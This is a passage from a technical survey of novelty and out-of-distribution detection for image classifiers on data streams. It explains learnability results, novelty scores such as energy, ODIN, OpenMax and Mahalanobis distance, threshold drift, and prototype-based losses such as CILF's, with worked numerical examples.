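Fang and colleagues, extending their 2022 conference paper, prove that no algorithm trained only on labelled images of known classes can do without such assumptions. They call detection "learnable" for a set of situations if the error of a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation in the set as its training set grows. A situation consists of the known images, the novel images and the share of the stream that is novel.

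Their first result is that detection isn't learnable if every situation is possible, except for trivial families of classifiers. This is because known and novel images can overlap. Suppose half of the known images and half of the novel ones are identical grey blurs, and the detector gets everything else right. If 10% of the stream is novel, accepting the blurs as known gives an error rate of 5%, while flagging them gives 45%. If 90% is novel, accepting them gives 45% and flagging them 5%. The training images are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use.

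Detection can be unlearnable even when the known and novel classes don't overlap. Fang and colleagues' second result shows this for families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is normally finite for neural networks. If such a family can flag any given image as novel and can also accept infinitely many images as known, detection isn't learnable. Intuitively, a finite set of cat photographs leaves gaps that could contain more cats or foxes, and the training photographs are compatible with either.

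Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that the failure remains even if the algorithm can choose any rule. But they also prove that detection becomes learnable if every novel image lies more than some fixed distance τ from every known one. Their procedure then amounts to accepting an image if it is within τ of a training image and flagging it otherwise. It never accepts a novel image, because novel images are all farther away than that. It wrongly flags known images that are more than τ from every training image, but these false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

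This is a quantitative form of separation, and the rule resembles ECSMiner's spheres. The theorem only covers flagging novel images one by one, so it doesn't require cohesion between them. ECSMiner requires cohesion to support the further claim that the flagged examples form a class.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap can be learnable when there are finitely many inputs and the family of classifiers is large enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are 256^3072 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. The guarantee describes what happens as the training set keeps growing, so it is of little use for a training set of 50,000 images.

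None of these theorems shows that a detector must fail on a particular dataset. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and common benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between known and unknown classes. If so, a good benchmark result may not carry over to a stream where the gap is smaller.

### Three hard cases

Suppose "dog" is a known class but the training photographs include no greyhounds. A greyhound isn't novel, because it belongs to a known class, so flagging it would be a false alarm. If the labels are breeds, the same photograph belongs to a novel class. A detector can't be right in both cases unless it has some information about how fine the labels are. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* adds to the confusion by calling a new breed of horse a "novelty" even when the task is to detect horses.

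Trucks are a novel class for a network trained only on automobiles, however similar the two look, because CIFAR-10 labels them separately. The definition is clear, but the classes are weakly separated, so trucks are likely to be hard to detect. Similarity can also help with discovery. *A Closer Look at Novel Class Discovery from the Labeled Set* (2022) compared different pairings of labelled and unlabelled ImageNet classes. Its measure of how much training on the labelled classes carries over to the unlabelled ones was higher when the classes were closer in meaning. A pickup truck is a harder case, because whoever answers the label query must decide whether it is an automobile, a truck or a class of its own.

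The third case is a class that was already in the network's pretraining data. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) describes this as a common problem, since most earlier work started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains some of the supposedly unseen classes. This overlap can inflate results. In *OV-VG* (2023), where the task is to locate an object in an image from a phrase describing it, performance rose substantially when pretraining had included the "novel" categories.

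Under the strict definition, a class that was labeled in the pretraining images isn't novel, even if the final list of classes omits it. A user still wants images of that class flagged, because the network has no output for it, even if pretraining made them easier to flag. But a researcher who wants to know how a detector handles unfamiliar objects has to remove the class from pretraining.

Deciding whether a class is novel takes judgement, because a network can learn much of what distinguishes it from related classes in the training data. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* removed desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs from ImageNet to make desk chairs new to a network. *The Pursuit of Knowledge* (2021) removed 68 ImageNet classes because they resembled the 60 classes it used as unknowns. Removing related classes is much harder when the pretraining images have no labels.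 In that case the class still counts as novel by the definition, but the network may already place its images close together in the embedding.

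## Novelty scores from open-set and out-of-distribution detection

Fang and colleagues proved that a detector trained only on known classes needs some assumption about the images it will receive. Some novelty scores rely on the assumption that an unfamiliar image produces low or evenly spread logits, and others on the assumption that its embedding lies far from those of the training images. Most of these scores can be added to a finished classifier without retraining it, so they are convenient baselines for stream methods like CILF.

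### Maximum softmax probability and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the probability of the predicted class. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image, so as a novelty score it becomes

novelty(x) = 1 − max over c of p(class c)

For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the largest softmax probability is 0.87 and the novelty score is 0.13. But adding the same constant to all the logits changes neither number, as the truck example showed.

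Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

E(x) = −T · log(sum over c of exp(logit of c / T))

T is a constant called the temperature. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that at T = 1, the energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and that an image with higher energy is more likely to be unfamiliar.

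| Logits for cat, dog, frog | Largest probability | Energy (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | −4.14 |
| 14, 12, 10 (10 added to each) | 0.87 | −14.14 |
| −6, −8, −10 (10 subtracted from each) | 0.87 | 5.86 |

At T = 1, the logarithm of the softmax confidence (the largest probability) equals the energy plus the largest logit. In the first row, that is −4.14 + 4 = −0.14, the logarithm of 0.87. The logarithm of the confidence is therefore the energy calculated after shifting all the logits so that the largest is zero. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image and a picture of a house number had similar confidences (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

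The weakness of energy is that ordinary training never sets the overall level of the logits. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit of a training image leaves the loss unchanged. One can define a probability density from the energy, but cross-entropy doesn't fit that density to the images, although Liu and colleagues describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. Researchers therefore need to test on each network whether unfamiliar images get higher energies.

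In their own tests, Liu and colleagues compared softmax and energy scores, setting each threshold so that 95% of known images passed, a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then measured the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. The literature calls this the false positive rate at 95% true positives, because it counts known images as the positives. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the miss rate was 51% with softmax and 33% with energy. On CIFAR-100, energy reduced it less, from 80% to 74%.

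Training can also set the energy level directly if a developer has a collection of unfamiliar images. The loss can include a penalty of (max(0, m − E(x)))² for each of these images, which pushes their energy above a margin m. With this fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 miss rate fell to 3%. The collection has to resemble the classes that arrive later, as it does when training an extra output for "other".

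### ODIN

ODIN keeps the softmax score but changes its inputs in two ways. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide the logits by a temperature T, often as high as 1,000:

p(class c; T) = exp(logit of c / T) / sum over j of exp(logit of j / T)

At T = 1,000 all the probabilities are nearly equal, but their order across images still carries information. When T is large, each exponential is close to a straight line, and for N classes the largest probability is approximately

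(1/N) · (1 + (largest logit − mean logit) / T)

The score now depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on how far it exceeds the second largest. For example, at T = 1, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.87, and logits of 6, 5 and −2 give 0.73. At T = 1,000 the second set scores higher, because its largest logit is 3 above the mean, compared with 2 for the first set. Adding a constant to all the logits still doesn't change the score.

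The second step alters the image slightly before scoring it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log p(ŷ; T) with respect to x)

Here ŷ is the predicted class. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the confidence, and ε is the size of the change. Liang and colleagues expected this change to raise the confidence of known images more than that of unfamiliar ones. It requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every image.

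For a DenseNet convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the miss rate on cropped images from the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a Wide ResNet, it reduced the miss rate only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

These figures depend on tuning that isn't possible on a stream. For each unfamiliar dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 of its images and chose the T and ε that gave the lowest miss rate on them. They also report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, which would make it possible to tune on another collection. But *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) notes that there is no general theoretical guarantee that a rule fitted to one set of unfamiliar images will work on another.

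### OpenMax and counterfactual images

OpenMax, which Bendale proposed for open-set recognition, adds an "unknown" output to a trained network without training it on unknown images. It first averages the activations of the correctly classified training images of each class, using one of the network's last layers. It then measures how far each of these images lies from its class mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The Weibull is a standard choice in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models unusually large or small values. For a new image at distance d from the mean of class c, the fitted curve gives

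F(d) = 1 − exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

where λ and κ are the scale and shape for that class. A value near 1 means that the image is farther out than nearly all the extreme training images. OpenMax removes this fraction of the class's logit and gives it to "unknown":

new logit of c = logit of c × (1 − F(d))

logit of unknown = sum over c of (logit of c × F(d))

It reduces the scores of the α highest-scoring classes, by less for the lower-ranked ones, and then applies softmax to all the outputs, including "unknown".

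Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog, that OpenMax adjusts only the top class, and that F is 0.75 for this image's distance from the cat mean. The cat logit falls to 1, and "unknown" gets the other 3. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.64, dog 0.24 and cat 0.09, so the system rejects the image. If F were 0.1, the cat logit would fall only to 3.6, and cat would have the highest probability, at 0.79.

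In 2018 Neal and colleagues took a different approach, which appears as CFO in the tables of Yang and colleagues' CILF paper. They generate artificial images that resemble known classes without belonging to any, and train the classifier on them as an extra class. An encoder turns a training image x into a short code, and a generator turns codes back into images. The method then searches for a code z that minimises

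‖z − encoder(x)‖² + log(1 + sum over c of exp(logit of c for generator(z)))

The first term keeps the new image similar to the original. The second is small only if all the logits are low. It is 4.16 for logits of 4, 2 and 0, but 0.003 for −6, −8 and −10. Minimizing both produces a "counterfactual" image, for example one that is nearly a cat but that the classifier no longer matches to any class. This avoids collecting examples of "other" by hand. The generated images still have to resemble the novel class that later appears, and nothing directs a search that starts from cats and dogs toward trucks.

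### Distances in the embedding

Instead of the logits, a detector can use the embedding F(x) and measure its distance from the known classes. Plain Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

novelty(x) = min over c of (F(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (F(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean embedding of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings around their class means. Suppose the embedding has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the mean along the first dimension scores 2²/4 = 1. An image 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because images of known classes rarely lie that far from the mean along that dimension.

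Mahalanobis distance assumes that the embeddings of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein found that embedding vectors vary so much in length that they strongly violate this assumption, and that dividing each vector by its length helps. No score is best on every pair of datasets. In Liu and colleagues' 2020 comparison, for example, Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than energy on CIFAR-10 but much better on CIFAR-100, where its miss rate was 55%.

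A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It stores the embeddings of the training images, usually scaled to length 1, and uses the distance to the k-th closest:

novelty(x) = ‖z(x) − z_k‖, where z(x) = F(x)/‖F(x)‖

Here z_k is the k-th nearest stored embedding. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single unusual training image. This score is close to the rule in Garov and Chaudhuri's theorem, which accepts an image if a training image lies within a fixed distance.

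Distances can also fail on images that look obviously wrong to a person. According to *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026), detectors that use embeddings can pick up subtle differences in content yet miss sensor noise or simple images with an unusual structure. The paper attributes this to the few directions in which embeddings vary most, which hide weaker signals in the other directions. Its nearest-neighbour method therefore scores the two groups of directions separately.

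All these distances are harder to use on streams because retraining changes the embedding. The old class means, covariance matrix and stored embeddings then no longer match the network. The system has to recompute them from past images, but it has kept only a small number of these.

### Image-text similarity

Networks such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, can compare an image with a class name. One part turns the image into a vector and another turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector of the same length. The similarity s_c is the cosine of the angle between them, and a common novelty score applies softmax to the similarities:

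novelty(x) = 1 − max over c of exp(s_c/τ) / sum over j of exp(s_j/τ)

where τ is again a temperature. The method needs the names of the known classes but no labelled images of them, so adding a class can be as simple as adding a name.

Adding the same constant to every similarity doesn't change the softmax, though, so the score ignores how high the similarities are overall. If a cat photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.24 to the three names and a truck photograph has 0.18, 0.13 and 0.12, both get the same score. Some variants address this by adding names of things outside the known classes, so that the truck photograph can match "truck" best. The captions used in pretraining probably mentioned trucks, which may partly explain a good result.

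### Choosing a threshold, and why it ages

The usual way to set a threshold requires only images of known classes. With 1,000 such labelled images held out of training, the developer can set the threshold so that 50 of them score above it, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 5%. This procedure does not control the miss rate, which depends on the novel images.

The 5% also holds only for that network and for similar images. Suppose that CILF or another system learns to recognize trucks and adds a fourth output for them. On a cat photograph, the new output gives a logit of 3, while the other logits are still 4, 2 and 0. The largest probability falls from 0.87 to 0.66, which makes the cat look more novel than before, but the energy falls from −4.14 to −4.42, which makes it look less novel. A threshold set before the update is now wrong for both scores, in opposite directions.

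Recomputing the threshold after every update fixes this, but it doesn't help with drift, because the stored images date from before the change. If the scores of known images follow a bell curve and a change in lighting raises them all by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 26%.

Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, tested whether scores can distinguish such a change from a new class. The network was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, then received batches of ordinary images from those classes, batches of such images with altered lighting and colour, and batches in which half the images were novel. Softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores separated the novel batches from the ordinary ones with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00, but separated them from the altered ones with AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57, close to chance. Oda didn't test a threshold over time,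 but the result suggests that raising it to exclude the altered images would also exclude the novel ones.

Oda's own method reached 0.99 on the same comparison by using the true labels of each batch to check whether the relation between embeddings and labels had changed. The network's predicted labels can't replace the true ones, because they add no information beyond the images. This is a good argument for label queries, since a person can recognise a dark photograph of a cat at once.

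A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how rare novel images are, so it doesn't control the share of flags that are wrong. In *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Zou and Liu run a statistical test on each incoming image and adjust the decision rule as the stream goes on, to keep the expected share of wrong flags below a chosen level. Such tests typically compare the new image's score with the scores of known images, so drift can make them less reliable too. No choice of threshold protects against someone who deliberately alters images so that the detector scores them as known, as Hein and colleagues did with images of noise.

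### DeepStreamCE and its successor

The scores described so far use the last layers of the network. DeepStreamCE, by Chambers and colleagues, uses activations from eight of the later layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network. For each image, these layers produce 47,104 numbers, which an autoencoder compresses to 100. The system then stores the compressed activations of correctly classified training images separately for each known class.

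When a new image arrives, VGG16 predicts a class, and DeepStreamCE compares the image's 100 numbers with the collection for that class. The comparison uses MCOD, a stream-clustering method that looks for small, dense groups of points. The image counts as known if it falls inside such a group, and as novel otherwise. The researchers defined a dense group by a minimum of 80 neighbours and a radius of 0.04. They chose these values after looking at precision and recall, so they used images of novel classes for tuning. New images never join the collections, so DeepStreamCE assesses each one separately. Unlike ECSMiner, it doesn't check whether the flagged images resemble each other.

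In each of eight experiments, Chambers and colleagues trained VGG16 on two CIFAR-10 classes and introduced a third as novel.

| Novel class | Known classes | F-measure, DeepStreamCE | F-measure, OpenMax | Precision / recall, DeepStreamCE | Precision / recall, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frog | airplane, automobile | 0.638 | 0.284 | 0.788 / 0.565 | 0.700 / 0.178 |
| cat | ship, truck | 0.436 | 0.170 | 0.615 / 0.414 | 0.750 / 0.096 |
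| deer | airplane, truck | 0.518 | 0.081 | 0.661 / 0.505 | 0.085 / 0.079 |
| bird | ship, truck | 0.531 | 0.158 | 0.666 / 0.502 | 0.735 / 0.089 |
| bird | airplane, ship | 0.281 | 0.206 | 0.527 / 0.192 | 0.191 / 0.225 |
| automobile | ship, truck | 0.088 | 0.104 | 0.361 / 0.050 | 0.640 / 0.057 |
| deer | cat, frog | 0.698 | 0.000 | 0.594 / 0.848 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| horse | cat, deer | 0.357 | 0.182 | 0.527 / 0.271 | 0.317 / 0.128 |

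DeepStreamCE had a higher F-measure than OpenMax in seven of the eight experiments (p = 0.016). It was slower, taking 324 milliseconds per image against 257 for OpenMax. Both methods nearly always failed to detect automobiles as a new class when trained on ships and trucks.

The F-measures overstate DeepStreamCE's performance. Its test sets contained 250 known and 250 novel images, so a detector that flagged every image would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F-measure of 0.667. DeepStreamCE beat that only once, with deer after cat and frog, and that row's precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 58% of the known images. The frog result has a lower F-measure but is arguably better, since DeepStreamCE caught 57% of the frogs with a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

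The comparison with OpenMax has a similar problem. OpenMax ran on a different mix, with 2,000 known images and 1,000 novel ones, for which flagging everything would give an F-measure of only 0.5. It also flagged far fewer images. Its false-alarm rate in the frog experiment was roughly 4%, so a looser threshold might have found many more frogs. The researchers fitted each Weibull curve to only the nine largest distances because that number worked best, but this choice may partly explain why OpenMax so rarely rejected an image. AUROC would have been a fairer measure.

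Two other choices limit the result. The researchers removed every test image that the network misclassified. These are probably the known images with the most unusual activations, and a working system would have to handle them. The network also had only two known classes, so it had to learn only the features that separate, for example, ships from trucks, and these may carry little information about automobiles.

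*A Streaming Approach to Data Discrepancy Detection and Adaptation* (Chambers, 2024) addresses both points with a successor called DeepStreamOS. The tests use two, four or six known classes and include misclassified images. DeepStreamOS replaces the autoencoder with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It computes the divergence between each layer's activations and the next layer's, so an image passing through VGG16's 20 hidden layers yields 19 numbers. It then applies MCOD as before.

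The thesis compares DeepStreamOS with OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine (EVM). Like OpenMax, EVM uses extreme value theory, but it works directly on the images. For novel classes from CIFAR-10, with VGG16 as the network, the average F-measure was 0.661 for DeepStreamOS, 0.314 for OpenMax and 0.674 for EVM. DeepStreamOS was much faster across the experiments, taking 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 29 for OpenMax and 599 for EVM.

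These test sets were also balanced, so flagging every image would again give 0.667, slightly more than DeepStreamOS achieved. The thesis also tests new subtypes of a known class, such as frogs for a network that has learned "animal" from other species. On these, DeepStreamOS with a smaller network, MobileNet, averaged exactly 0.667 with a standard deviation of zero, as one would expect if it flagged every image in every test.

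Chambers dropped outlier detection in her next system, AdaDeepStream. It trains a second, simpler classifier on the network's activations and flags a new class when the pattern of disagreement between the two classifiers changes.

### Do these scores measure novelty?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores based on logits or embedding distances don't measure the probability that an image comes from a different distribution than the training data. Logits measure how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose, and distances measure how unusual an embedding is. The researchers think that no adjustment to the scores can fix this mismatch.

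A ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified 95% of the test images correctly. But when it was shown dogs, which were not in its training data, their embeddings almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because training had never required the network to distinguish the two. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

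Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both known and unfamiliar images to find out how much of the error comes from the embedding itself. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even the linear classifier made mistakes on difficult ImageNet comparisons, so some of the error is likely to remain whatever formula is used to score the embedding.

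Choosing which directions of the embedding to use causes further errors. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to pick the directions that best separated them from familiar ones, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that worked well for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images will appear can't choose the best directions in advance.

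Novelty scores based on logits can confuse ambiguous images with novel ones. An ImageNet photograph may show objects of several classes, which makes the network uncertain even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was about 0.6.

Their argument also covers methods that model the density of the known images. Suppose known data follow a bell curve around 0 and novel data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among known data, so they get the same density score. Yet 2 is about 7 times as likely to come from the novel data as from the known data, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the known data. A detector can't distinguish the two cases without some information about the novel data.

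Several proposed remedies help less than one might hope:

- **An extra class for unfamiliar images.** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes.
- **Training for uncertainty on outliers.** This improved detection of most unfamiliar datasets, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. In a stream with drift, that is a high price.
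- **Larger models.** Detection improved with broad pretraining. Still, even for the largest model they tested, the linear classifier that had access to the unfamiliar images made errors of more than 5% on a difficult comparison.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to this argument but calls his work complementary. He found that a detector of unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, because the supposedly novel class, memos, was in the training data. When he removed memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Some poor results may therefore reflect a faulty benchmark. But he checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no sign that their usual construction causes this leak. In his corrected tests, a classifier with access to the novel examples still did better than any ordinary detector, as Li and colleagues would predict.

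A score can be useful without measuring novelty itself, as long as it correlates with novelty in a given stream. Oda's AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on unaltered images show that this is sometimes the case. A system that goes on to learn the new class also doesn't need to detect every image of it.

This reply doesn't fix the detector in the dog example, because if dogs and cats share a region of the embedding, flagging more images mostly flags more cats. The developer also still has to find out when a score can be trusted. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks. Many worked well with standard training but got worse when the training method changed, so the way a network learns its embedding can matter as much as the formula later applied to it.

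## Prototype losses that shape the embedding

A distance score works only if the embedding places images of novel classes away from those of known classes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Difficult Novel Class Detection in Semisupervised Streaming Data* that most stream detectors may depend on tightly grouped known classes or on a wide gap between known and novel ones. ECSMiner, for example, assumes that the data already have both properties. CILF and several related methods instead train the network to produce them, using losses that pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart.

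These losses act only on the known classes, and the bet is that novel images will then land in the gaps.

### How cross-entropy can leave a class spread out

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the cat logit equals the first number while the dog logit equals its negative. A cat image at (3, 0) gets logits of 3 and −3, and a cross-entropy loss of 0.0025. Cat images at (3, 50) and (3, −50) get the same loss, because the second number doesn't affect either logit. Cat embeddings can therefore spread out along a long strip, and the network will mistake a truck for a cat if the truck's embedding lands anywhere on it.

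Cross-entropy pushes images away from the boundary between classes. Moving the cats from 3 to 4 along the first dimension reduces the loss to 0.0003. But this doesn't gather the cats in one place, and every point in the plane is still assigned to one of the two classes. Training may well produce compact classes even though the loss doesn't require them.

The 2018 paper *Robust Classification With Convolutional Prototype Learning* proposed one of the first prototype losses for deep networks. It attributes the poor robustness of convolutional networks to the softmax layer's assumption that the number of classes is fixed. Yang and colleagues add that an ordinary output layer is hard to extend when a new class arrives.

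### The two parts of CILF's loss

CILF trains a ResNet-18 to minimise

L = L_intra + λ · L_inter

The names refer to compactness within a class and separation between classes. L_intra is a cross-entropy loss in which the probabilities come from distances instead of from an output layer:

p(class c) = exp(−α · ‖F(x) − μ_c‖²) / sum over m of exp(−α · ‖F(x) − μ_m‖²)

Here μ_c is the prototype of class c, and α controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. CILF sets α to 0.3. An image at squared distances of 2, 6 and 12 from the cat, dog and frog prototypes then has probabilities of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04 for those classes. If the image is a cat, its loss is −log 0.74, or 0.30.

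Each prototype starts as the mean embedding of its class. The network then trains for 20 epochs, which are passes through the training images, and the prototypes move after each one:

new μ_c = β · old μ_c + (1 − β) · current class mean

With β = 0.8, a prototype at 10 moves only to 11 when its class mean has moved to 15. This running average limits the effect of a few odd images, but it makes the prototype lag behind the network. If the class mean stayed at 15, the prototype would still be about 0.5 short after ten epochs.

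L_inter is a triplet loss. An ordinary triplet consists of an image (the anchor), another image of the same class and an image of a different class. Most randomly chosen triplets are already in the right order and contribute nothing, so training is slow. CILF therefore takes one image from every other class and uses only the nearest:

loss for image i = max(0, m + d(i, p) − smallest d(i, n))

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings, p is an image of the same class, n ranges over the images from other classes, and m is the required margin. Take m = 5. If another cat is at a squared distance of 4 from the anchor and the images from other classes are at 6, 15 and 30, the loss is 5 + 4 − 6 = 3. Training then pulls the two cats together and pushes away the image at 6. The loss reaches zero once the nearest image of another class is at least 5 farther away than the other cat.

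Yang and colleagues don't report the value of m, although it determines how wide the gaps should be. On CIFAR-10, they tested weights from 0.01 to 100 for the triplet term when adapting the network to a new window. AUROC was higher for weights above 1, which suggests that the term helps, though they used a weight of 1 in their main experiments. They report no experiment that replaces L_intra with ordinary cross-entropy, so it's unclear how much the distance-based probability contributes.

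### What the distance probability hides

According to Yang and colleagues, L_intra makes each class compact and L_inter adds the separation between classes. A small calculation, which their paper does not include, casts doubt on this division of labour. Put the cat prototype at (0, 0) and the dog prototype at (4, 0), with α = 0.3:

| Position of the image | Squared distance to cat | Squared distance to dog | Probability of cat |
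|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 21 | 0.998 |
| (−0.5, 9.99) | 100 | 120 | 0.998 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 0.992 |

The image in the second row is far from both prototypes, but its probability is the same as in the first row. Adding 99 to both squared distances lowers both logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The probability therefore can't be used to tell whether an image is far from every known class. The squared distance to the nearest prototype rises from 1 in the first row to 100 in the second, so a detector built on this embedding should use that distance as its novelty score.

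The last row shows that an image exactly on the cat prototype gets a lower probability than one slightly beyond it, because moving away from the dog prototype widens the difference between the two distances. L_intra alone therefore doesn't pull images onto their prototype.

When we subtract one squared distance from another, the ‖F(x)‖² terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the embedding's values plus a constant. With one prototype per class, CILF's formula is therefore an ordinary softmax layer with weights 2αμ_c and constants −α‖μ_c‖², and it allows the same long strips as before.

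The triplet term does prevent them. Suppose the first two images in the table are both cats. The squared distance between them is 83, while the squared distance from the first cat to a dog on its prototype is 21. With m = 5, the triplet loss is 5 + 83 − 21 = 67, so training pulls the cats together strongly. Much of the compactness in CILF probably comes from this triplet term, which Yang and colleagues introduced for separation.

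### Adding a class without a new output layer

Yang and colleagues call their network "decoupled" because its class probabilities don't depend on a separate output layer. Adding a truck class to an ordinary ResNet-18 requires adding a row of 512 weights and one constant to the output layer, then training them from arbitrary starting values. In CILF, the mean embedding of some labelled truck images becomes a new prototype, and the probability formula gains one term. If three truck images have embeddings of (0, 8), (1, 9) and (2, 10), the truck prototype is (1, 9).

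This is convenient, but an ordinary network can do it too. Because CILF's formula is equivalent to a softmax layer, a developer could compute a new row of weights from the mean truck embedding and add it to the network.

Neither approach helps if the embedding doesn't already separate the new class. For example, if the truck prototype is only 1 unit from the automobile prototype, even an image exactly on the truck prototype gets a probability of just 0.57 for "truck", with only these two classes considered. CILF therefore retrains the whole network once it has labels for the new class.

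### Direct pulls toward the prototype

Convolutional prototype learning (2018) also computes probabilities from squared distances. But it learns its prototypes by gradient descent along with the network's weights, whereas CILF computes them by averaging embeddings. It can also give a class several prototypes, which suits a class with several typical appearances, such as cars seen from the front and from the side.

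The method adds a term that CILF lacks. *Visual and Semantic Prototypes-Jointly Guided CNN for Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2019), which adapts the method to recognising unseen classes from descriptions, writes this "prototype loss" for an image of class y as

‖F(x) − μ_y‖²

For the first two images in the table, this is 1 and 100, so the loss now penalises the distant cat. The prototype loss alone would be lowest if the network put every image and prototype at the same point. The cross-entropy term prevents this by penalising the network when it cannot tell the classes apart. *Robust Classification With Convolutional Prototype Learning* interprets the extra term as a model in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, similar to the assumption behind Mahalanobis distance. In its experiments, the method classified images about as accurately as an ordinary convolutional network, or better.

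Another solution is to change how the distances become probabilities. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) trains a later version of the network with a one-versus-all loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision with its own probability. These probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be low. As an illustration, let the probability of a class be

1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 · (10 − squared distance)))

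where 10 acts as a threshold. A squared distance of 1 then gives 0.94, and a squared distance of 100 gives practically zero. The distant image gets a near-zero probability for both cat and dog, which is a good reason to flag it. The threshold now has to be right, though, and the paper stresses how much it matters for detecting unfamiliar images.

### Limits on the distance between pairs

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2018), in *Co-Representation Learning For Classification and Novel Class Detection via Deep Networks*, use no prototypes. Their method, RLCN, trains on pairs of images and sets separate limits for pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes:

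same class: squared distance < τ − γ

different classes: squared distance > τ + γ

With the values Wang and colleagues use, τ = 3 and γ = 1, two images of cats should be at a squared distance below 2, and an image of a cat and one of a dog should be at a squared distance above 4. The more common contrastive loss pulls images of the same class toward a distance of zero. They consider that too strict for real images, since photographs of one class can differ a lot.

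They combined this pairwise loss with one-versus-all classification and trained a small network with two convolutional layers on half of the classes in each dataset, using the other half as novel classes. The table lists the miss rate and then the false-alarm rate, in per cent. DOC is a one-versus-all network without a pairwise loss, and "softmax" is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
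|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 42.0 / 1.9 | 63.7 / 3.1 | 64.3 / 5.2 | 63.1 / 5.3 |
| DOC | 42.1 / 1.9 | 62.2 / 3.0 | 63.7 / 4.9 | 61.2 / 5.0 |
| RLCN with contrastive loss | 29.7 / 1.5 | 51.0 / 2.6 | 58.8 / 3.9 | 55.1 / 3.9 |
| RLCN | 29.9 / 1.4 | 49.8 / 2.2 | 55.1 / 3.9 | 53.1 / 3.3 |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey images of clothing. RLCN had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than softmax and DOC on all four datasets, so its advantage can't come just from a looser threshold. This is better evidence for shaping the embedding than a comparison with older stream detectors, because all four methods in the table use deep networks. However, RLCN also divides its logits by a temperature of 6 before applying softmax, so the pairwise loss may not explain all of its advantage. On a fifth dataset, of *New York Times* articles, RLCN's miss rate was only slightly lower than softmax's (56.5%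 versus 59.0%).

The pairwise loss also helped ordinary classification when labels were scarce. With 2,000 MNIST training images, accuracy was 96.5% for RLCN and 94.9% for softmax. With 10,000 images, accuracy was 98.5% and 97.2%, respectively.

Still, RLCN missed more than half of the novel images in CIFAR-10. Its final decision also depends on a softmax probability, even though the pairwise loss organises the embedding by distance.

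### CSIM

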